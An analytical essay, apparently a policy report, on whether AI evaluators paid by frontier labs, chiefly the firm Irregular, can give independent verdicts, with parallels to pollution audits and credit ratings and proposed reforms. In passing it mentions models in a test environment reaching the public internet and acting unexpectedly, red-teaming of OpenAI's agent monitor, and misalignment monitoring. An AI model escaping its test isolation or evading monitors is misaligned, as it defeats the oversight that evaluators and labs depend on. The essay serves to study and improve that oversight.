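- If it helps a model get better at finding and repairing flaws, the model will probably get better at exploiting them too. Irregular would then be measuring a danger that it had helped to create.
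- If its training exercises resemble its test challenges, the model may score well through practice on that kind of problem, and the score would overstate its general skill.

In the last two cases, the training would raise the model's score and make the model look more dangerous. The lab might not welcome that, and Irregular could be slow to admit that its own exercises had caused the higher score.

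An audit firm with smaller clients may provide such services if it applies safeguards, such as using different staff for the two jobs or having someone uninvolved review the audit. Irregular has not said whether it uses such safeguards. It is probably large enough to set up two teams, but both would answer to the same two founders, who also negotiate with the labs.

Auditors of public interest entities must also make sure the public can see how much the client paid for the audit and how much it paid the firm for other services. IESBA regards a large share of other fees as a threat to independence in itself, because the firm may fear losing the client's other business if the audit goes badly. Irregular has disclosed only that its revenue is millions of dollars a year, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab pays it mainly for testing or for security research and training.

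If the auditors' ban applied in full, a lab that hired Irregular to test its models could not also hire it to build defences. Few people understand both advanced hacking and frontier models, so Irregular would be much harder to replace than the consulting arm of a large company's accountants. Labs would also have reason to give the better-paid building work to the strongest specialists and leave the testing to others.

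An evaluator could still help make a model safer under the ban. SecureBio, for example, reported a weakness in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra and left OpenAI to change the model. Under the auditors' rules, Irregular could do the same with its hacking results, but it could not help train the model.

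## The argument that payment by the labs biases the verdict

The accountants' code treats any fee that a client negotiates and pays as a threat to the auditor's judgement, and accepts such fees anyway. Whether money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta really changes what Irregular writes about their models is a separate question. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Irregular's income, and its value to investors, depend on a few labs.
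2. A lab can stop hiring an evaluator whose findings cost it money or delay a release.
3. Outsiders can't tell a softened verdict from an accurate one.
4. Irregular's published verdicts will therefore tend to be milder than the evidence warrants.

The argument is that payment by the labs tends to bias the verdict, which can happen without anyone lying. An evaluator can soften a report by ending a run early or by describing a model's near success as a failure, and may find each choice reasonable.

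### Clients who compete with each other

Irregular's dependence on the labs is the best-documented part of the argument, since three of them supplied most of its revenue in 2025. The usual defence is that its clients are rivals, so if OpenAI left because of a harsh report, Anthropic, Google and Meta could keep paying, and they might think better of Irregular for criticising a competitor. Irregular also earns some money from governments.

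Competition between the labs helps keep Irregular's ranking of their models unbiased. Irregular runs the same private challenges on several labs' models, so if it went easy on one lab, the others' models would look more dangerous by comparison and their owners might complain. But no lab has a reason to complain if Irregular is equally gentle with everyone, so competition does much less to prevent bias in statements about how dangerous a model is, such as the conclusion that Muse Spark did not materially alter the threat landscape.

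### What a lab can do about bad news

A lab controls both the fee and access to the model. According to earlier research summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A lab that was unhappy with Irregular could allow fewer days for the next test, or send the next model elsewhere, without ending the contract. Curi (2026) mentions in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a wide range of companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients, although few of them could match Irregular's hacking tests.

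Irregular apparently kept all its clients after the summer's breaches, which suggests that it has some bargaining power. But the breaches are an imperfect test of whether a lab would leave over an unwelcome verdict, because the labs could blame Irregular for the open connection, whereas such a verdict would be about the lab's own product.

OpenAI's promise that no payment depends on the results is a weak objection to the argument, which is mainly about whether the lab will hire Irregular again.

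A better objection is that labs need accurate numbers. A lab that believed a report understating its model's hacking ability would set its filters too loosely, and it might discover the mistake when criminals used the model. Labs also run their own hacking tests, so their staff would probably notice if Irregular's results were too low.

This reasoning is convincing for the report that the lab reads. But a lab can want a blunt private report and a mild public one, and a right to approve publication, like the one in OpenAI's contract excerpts, could give it both. The argument that payment biases the verdict therefore applies mostly to what Irregular publishes, and gives little reason to think that Irregular misleads the labs.

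### Reputation and the chance of discovery

The main argument for trusting a paid assessor is that auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading labs, makes this argument. Irregular sells its judgement, so proof that it had softened a verdict could ruin it.

Reputation restrains an evaluator only if somebody can discover that it softened its findings. Irregular keeps most of its challenges and its run counts private, and the labs, which know the most about its work, would benefit from a mild report. The best outside check is AISI, which tests many of the same models and often publishes the number of attempts. A reader would notice if Irregular called a model harmless and AISI watched it take over a company network, but could easily attribute a smaller disagreement to differences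 between the tests.

The following calculation illustrates how much depends on the chance of discovery. All its figures are invented except the $1.5 billion valuation, which comes from press reports of an unfinished funding round. Suppose Irregular is about to publish a report that one of its clients will dislike.

| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future fees from this lab | $5 million a year for three years | $15 million |
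| Extra chance that the lab leaves because of the report | 10 percentage points | |
| Expected loss of fees | 10% of $15 million | $1.5 million |
| Fall in the company's value if the lab leaves | 20% of $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| Expected loss of value | 10% of $300 million | $30 million |

The $30 million already allows for the lost fees. It is much larger than those fees because investors are paying for the future business that early access to models might bring. A venture-backed company can therefore be under strong pressure even when the lab's fee is small.

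Now suppose Irregular softens the report, and exposure would halve the company's value, costing $750 million. On money alone, softening pays only if the chance of exposure is below $30 million ÷ $750 million, or 4%. If the unwelcome report would raise the chance of losing the lab by only one percentage point, the break-even point falls to 0.4%. So reputation could be a strong restraint or a weak one, depending on the chance of exposure and the added chance of losing the lab, neither of which anyone outside the company can estimate well.

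### Two evaluators that differ only in who pays

Two hypothetical evaluators, North and South, have equally skilled staff and the same private challenges. Each spends three days testing the same unreleased model with its safeguards off. The lab that built the model pays North, and a public fund pays South. In both tests the model completes 4 of 11 simulated attacks and is close to finishing a fifth when the budget runs out.

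Both evaluators must decide whether to rerun the fifth attack with a larger budget and how to describe the result. North's staff know that the lab will soon choose a tester for its next model. They don't raise the budget, because they had fixed it in advance, and they write that the model "remains unreliable". South's staff rerun the attack, the model succeeds, and they write that it "can complete nearly half of the attacks we tried". Neither report contains a false statement, and a reviewer who saw only one would find nothing wrong with it.

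The example shows that a payment bias would probably appear in the budgets, reruns and wording, where the evaluator has a lot of freedom, rather than in the flags, which are hard to fake.

It also shows that the payment argument leaves out a pressure that exists without the fee. South still needs the lab's permission to test the next model, so it too has a reason to be gentle. North has more to lose from reporting bad news, because it would lose money as well as access.

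Real nonprofits are in South's position or a more complicated one. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, but Curi reports that critics have still singled out people there for their ties to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

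An evaluator can also have financial ties to a lab's employees. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025 and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%, while the labs themselves gave nothing. Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations by November 2026.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, generalises from cases like these. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". In the sequel, he imagines an evaluator with charitable funding who gets a job offer from the lab he is assessing, at four times his salary plus shares. Few readers would trust the evaluator's report,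 even though the lab paid no fee for it.

These examples weaken the claim that only paid evaluators are biased. They don't help Irregular much, because it has the same access problem and the labs also pay it. It has also published less about its income than Transluce.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Some of the pressure on Irregular is instead toward high hacking scores, which can advertise a model. Curi notes that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models, for instance by their scores in coding and mathematics. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complained to her that many evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world".

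Alarm about AI hacking can also help sell security services. Frenkel's August 2026 New York Times article, *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, describes how Irregular scores a model's hacking and then recommends safeguards against misuse. The ordinary businesses it hopes to win as customers will spend more on security if they think AI attackers are formidable.

Lahav's comments on the summer's breaches fit this motive. He told Frenkel that the models had compounded Irregular's error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, and that "the AI models are getting really good". This presents a tester's mistake as evidence that more testing is needed. Irregular's August statement, however, played down the main incident.

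The two statements are compatible, because an evaluator can keep a client happy by being mild about its model while attracting new customers by being alarming about AI in general. Irregular's mild verdicts are consistent with this pattern, though an honest evaluator could have reached the same ones.

Exaggeration can also do harm, because a lab that overrates its model's hacking ability may block security teams from using the model to repair their systems. But Irregular is more likely to soften its findings than to exaggerate them, since its reports are approved by the client rather than by future customers.

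### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that client payment can corrupt an assessor comes from pollution audits of factories in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

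The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

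The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
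- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise checks on a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors had apparently been writing down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

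Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. The regulator punished those plants most severely, sometimes by cutting off their electricity.

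The finding most relevant to Irregular is that auditors who worked under both systems reported differently under each. Lahav and Nevo may be scrupulous, but good reporting can depend on more than the reporter's character.

The size of the effect in Gujarat doesn't carry over to Irregular. The researchers changed four things at once and can't say how much the source of the money alone mattered. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so checking and rewards probably mattered a lot. Gujarat's auditors also sold a cheap report that a regulator barely read, whereas Irregular earns millions of dollars from clients who use its results. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with few auditors, like Irregular's, but they add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

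Softened verdicts would also be harder to detect in AI testing. The researchers could spot false reports because the readings clustered just below a numerical limit. OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels in words, and Irregular's published verdicts contain no pass mark, so a softened verdict would leave no such cluster.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, resemble Irregular more closely. There are few of them, their work takes expertise, and their reputation matters to their business. A better rating lets a company borrow more cheaply. Investors once paid for ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

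The four-year gap provided a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The comparison with Moody's rules out the explanation that bonds in general had become safer.

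Ratings rose by about 20% of a category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was strongest. In the version that Jiang and colleagues published in 2012, these were bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

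Lee et al. (2021) report that agencies paid by issuers claim to judge credit more accurately because issuers give them private information. Irregular could make a similar argument, since it gets to see unreleased models with their safeguards off. But if better information explained the higher ratings, the favoured borrowers should have repaid at least as reliably as others with the same rating.

*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) tested this in India, where a 2010 rule made rating agencies disclose what they earned from each client apart from ratings. It compared ratings that different agencies gave to the same company in the same year. An agency that also sold the company other services, such as risk consulting, rated it 0.3 notches better on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. The gap was larger where the company paid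 more for these services. Companies that bought them also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so their better ratings did not reflect lower risk.

This is the closest parallel to Irregular's security advice and its help with training models, and a reason to worry more about those services than about the testing fee. India's disclosure rule made the study possible, and no comparable figures exist for AI evaluators.

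Other research makes it less clear that a different payer would solve the problem. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay, and found that neither model produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want to buy such bonds but face rules that limit their choices by rating, so a generous rating helps the people who pay for it. Similarly, a fund that wanted the public to take AI risks more seriously could push South, the imaginary evaluator, towards alarming verdicts.

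A second rater seems to improve the work of one that is paid by the companies it rates. CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014) summarises a study which found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, began to cover the same companies. AISI's tests may have a similar effect on Irregular, at least for the models that both assess.

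Credit ratings are easier to check than hacking tests because borrowers eventually repay or default. A model's real harm is much harder to trace, and the lab may have replaced the model before anyone measures the harm. Researchers needed a large set of bonds and an unusual change in billing to detect a bias of a fifth of a rating category. Outsiders could not detect a bias of that size in Irregular's reports, of which there are only about a dozen.

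### Published positions on paid evaluation

Few of the published proposals would ban payment altogether. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts both nonprofit and for-profit auditors if they have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. It is wary of "material" revenue from a client, meaning enough that it could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence, and it favours restrictions on other services. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, and that political and ideological conflicts are harder to contain. The Indian ratings suggest that this is too optimistic about financial conflicts, because the agencies in that study already had to disclose.

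Transluce has a similar policy. It may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses the payment publicly, and it requires the lab to disclose it too, including when the lab uses the result to satisfy a regulator.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who work inside the labs to have no "other significant commercial business" with a lab, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) repeats these conditions as a minimum. The word "other" seems to allow an evaluation fee. Irregular isn't an embedded evaluator, but if the conditions applied to it, its testing contracts might meet them, while its security and training work probably would not. OpenAI's right to approve publications would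 also conflict with editorial control.

The critics object to the whole arrangement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" goes too far, given AISI's work, but Irregular is such a vendor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

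Commercial testers also have defenders, mostly on practical grounds. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told Frenkel that the world needs companies such as Irregular to test models, though with better safeguards. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well placed to judge what models can do. Some defenders also have a commercial interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and her company, Schellman, provides the accredited assurance services that the article discusses, according to its disclosure.

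Nobody in this debate has evidence on AI evaluators comparable to the Gujarat results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* calls for research into when, why and how independent evaluators can be swayed. Critics and defenders of paid testing would need that research to settle their disagreement.

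## Arrangements that would separate payment from the verdict

An evaluator paid by AI labs could be more independent of them if someone else set the fee, chose the tester or checked the work. Governments, researchers and the labs have tried or proposed six such arrangements.

Two episodes in Irregular's history help in comparing these arrangements. In August 2025, Irregular published its assessment of GPT-5 only after OpenAI had reviewed the text. From January to July 2026, Irregular's test environment had openings to the public internet that nobody noticed. Only the first is a problem of independence, so a reform that fixes one may not fix the other.

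| Arrangement | Effect on the client's approval | Effect on the open connection |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | None, unless the fund also writes the contract | None |
| Evaluator assigned by an outsider | Weaker pressure, same clause | None |
| Spot checks by a second tester | A softened score is easier to expose | Likely discovery, if the checks cover the environment |
| Right to publish | Removes it | Earlier public news, no earlier discovery |
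| Accreditation | Depends on the standard | Likely discovery at inspection |
| Government testing | Gives readers a second result | None |

### A common fund

Labs would pay a levy into a fund, and the fund would pay the evaluators. A formula would set the levy, for example as a share of each lab's spending on computing. An evaluator that reported bad news about OpenAI would earn the same fee the next year. This would remove most of the self-interest threat from testing fees. The Gujarat experiment paid its auditors this way, though it changed other things at the same time.

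Deciding who runs the fund is harder than financing it. Labs on its board could favour lenient testers, and donors might prefer testers who report alarming results. If four labs each paid $5 million a year for testing, the fund would need $20 million a year. METR's *Updates* records that the nonprofit raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to cover that for three and a half years.

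A fund could fairly easily pay for Irregular's capture-the-flag work. But Irregular would still sell security advice and help with training to the same labs, and some of its investors would still own shares in OpenAI. To end those sales, the fund would have to make Irregular choose between testing and its other services. Even then, OpenAI could insist on approving the text as a condition of access to its model. A different payer also would not have closed the network connection.

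### METR, which takes no money from the labs

METR is the closest existing example of evaluation without client fees. It is funded mainly by donations, refuses them from employees of frontier labs, and reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. The labs do give METR free use of their models, a benefit it describes as significant.

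METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's Risk Report is a good test of how much this independence matters. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was the same, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

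Anthropic had a veto and commented on the draft. METR then made minor changes, but none altered a conclusion. METR (2026) had already criticized the company in May, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models automating research. METR later published an updated version of the May review but still recommends the original, which is based on the report as METR first received it.

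Irregular's published assessments contain nothing as blunt about a client. Its dependence on fees may be the reason, but METR and Irregular also do different jobs. METR was judging an argument, which invites criticism, while Irregular mostly counts the flags a model captures in hacking tests. Despite its criticism, METR reached the same overall verdict on the risk as Anthropic.

Donor funding also leaves other threats in place. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw the authority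 it gives METR. The staffing point is fair, since METR's website lists 27 technical staff and six METR employees now work inside one lab, Anthropic.

### Assignment by someone other than the lab

An outside body would keep a list of qualified evaluators and pick one for each model, either at random or in rotation. This arrangement would do the most to protect evaluators from intimidation, because a lab could no longer punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. Rotation would also limit how familiar an evaluator becomes with any one lab.

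The list would be very short, however, perhaps only Irregular, METR and Apollo Research for advanced hacking tests. If the three took turns, each new model would face different private challenges from the last one, so nobody could measure progress from one model to the next. A tester new to a lab's models would probably also bring out less of their hacking ability in the few days a test usually allows. And labs would have to give their unreleased models to firms they had not chosen.

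The EU's AI Act includes a version of this. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use this power to investigate compliance or serious risks, but not for routine tests before release. The experts must be independent of any provider of AI models. Irregular would almost certainly fail that condition, because most of its revenue comes from providers.

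Assigning evaluators would not remove an approval clause from a contract, but an evaluator that did not fear losing its next job would have less reason to soften its draft. Assignment would not have affected the open connection.

### Spot checks by a second tester

A second tester would repeat a sample of Irregular's work without warning. This would make giving in to a threat riskier, because a softened result would be more likely to be discovered, though it would not directly remove the threat.

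In the earlier hypothetical, softening a report the client would dislike was profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 4%. If a second tester repeated one in five assessments and caught half of the softened reports among them, that chance would be 10%, and an evaluator that cared only about money would report honestly.

At $20 a run, repeating a fifth of the 197 FrontierCyber challenges 30 times each would add only about $24,000 in computing costs. Secrecy is the larger obstacle, since the second tester would need Irregular's private challenges and another copy of the unreleased model.

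Outside researchers already test the labs' own monitoring in a similar way. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year, also with new findings.

A check of that kind in Irregular's environment would probably have uncovered the open connection, whereas rerunning the tests on another firm's computers would have missed it. Trying to load a public web page from inside the test machines would have exposed Opus 4.7's direct internet access. The other openings were less direct and would have taken longer to find. Anthropic admitted in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers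 to verify the isolation themselves before each evaluation, but an unannounced outside inspector would also learn whether they do.

Irregular could submit to such checks at any time. It would be a poor choice to carry them out on others, because the models involved would usually belong to its own clients.

### A guaranteed right to publish

Under this arrangement, the contract would let the lab remove narrow categories of confidential information from a report but not block the report itself. This most directly addresses OpenAI's approval clause, and the labs have begun to accept versions of it.

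Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) on the French technology site Clubic. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

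That exception turned out to be large. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep back information that could help other developers move faster. METR was entitled to disclose the removals and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still mostly cannot check its verdict.

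Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, set more careful limits on what OpenAI can ask to have removed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm.

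Irregular should ask for terms like Apollo's. Its scores, run counts and dates of access would rarely reveal a lab's secrets, so a client would have little to remove. The risk to the lab is that outsiders hold more of its information. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information.

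The right would have dealt with OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 assessment, but not with OpenAI's freedom to hire a different evaluator afterwards. It would not have helped anyone find the open connection, because Irregular did not know about it. Once Irregular did know, it could have used the right to announce in August that a fourth lab was affected, provided that the right covered faults in the evaluator's own systems.

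### Accreditation

An accrediting body would set standards for evaluators, inspect them and withdraw approval from those that fell short. The European think tank interface has proposed that the EU's AI Office run such a scheme, covering competence, independence and organisational integrity. It argues that labs would share sensitive information more readily with evaluators the Office had vetted.

Accreditation is well suited to the self-review threat, because a standard can forbid a firm from testing defences it built. It does little about fees, since clients pay accredited accountants too. It would also be slow to set up and easier for large firms to afford than for small ones. The standards would need to cover a firm's procedures more than its tests, because tests go out of date too fast. Axios quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that models now reach top scores within months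 on evaluations meant to stay hard for years.

Irregular would pass an accreditor's test of technical skill, but its independence is more doubtful. Under the rough standard in Anthropic's October announcement, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Irregular has no known shareholding in a lab, but it would fail any strict limit on financial dependence. Anthropic may not apply its standard strictly. The evaluators it named were METR, SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting company that had announced a partnership with Anthropic in 2025 to bring its models to businesses. An accreditor with no product to sell could be stricter.

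Of the six arrangements, accreditation and spot checks would have done the most to address the open connection. An inspector would have asked how Irregular verified its isolation, who watched the network traffic, and when someone had last tested the isolation and monitoring. Irregular would have risked losing its accreditation. An accreditor would also have to ban clauses requiring the client's approval, or at least make evaluators disclose them.

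### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU goes further than the United States in asking for outside evaluation. Companies can voluntarily use its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

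Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out two exemptions:

- The lab can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply.
- The lab can't find a suitably qualified evaluator to appoint.

The first exemption relies partly on comparable benchmark scores, which could be a poor guide to hacking ability. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on Irregular's network attack challenges, yet Astra was far more dangerous. interface had wanted a narrower exemption, available only after a four-week search had failed to find an assessor. The Decoder reported that an early draft of the Code called for the AI Office and suitable third parties to test models before deployment. In the final version the lab appoints the evaluator,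 so it could choose Irregular if the AI Office accepted the company as independent.

In the United States the main federal commitment is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that six companies had agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the labs had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. This is still the client-pays model, and Desai was writing about this accord when she asked who audits the AI auditors. Irregular could compete for the work as it stands.

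State law requires less than EU law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. Congress could override even the disclosure requirement. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

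A requirement to hire an outside evaluator does not determine who approves the report. It might also have made the events of summer 2026 worse by sending more models through Irregular's environment while the connection was open.

### Testing by government institutes

A government institute takes no fees from the labs and has no investors, so it removes the self-interest threat more completely than a common fund would. The UK's AI Security Institute is the leading example. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter cited it as a model for the AI Office, whose safety unit they wanted to expand to 100 staff. They praised the institute's head-hunters, recruiting trips to California and unusually high pay for technical staff, which had drawn people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hiring from the labs brings expertise but also the familiarity threat. The drafters also noted that the institute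 has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on the labs' cooperation.

The US government was less organised. In July Axios reported that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring frontier models' abilities, and that leading labs were objecting to the largely ad hoc testing then in use. Classified results may help officials, but the public can read even less of them than of an assessment approved by a client. Governments also have interests of their own, since they want AI companies to succeed and some want to use the models' hacking skills themselves.

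Irregular already works as a contractor for the UK government and the European Union, among others, but it has not published what the contracts are worth. The income makes it a little less dependent on the labs. But the UK government uses SOLVE, Irregular's difficulty scale, so its institute may share some of Irregular's mistakes. The institute also helps to fund METR, so none of the three is fully independent of the others.

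Government testing gives readers a second result to compare with a client-approved assessment, as it did for GPT-5.5. It does not protect outsiders from attacks by models, as the institute's July incident showed, though the institute noticed it within days.
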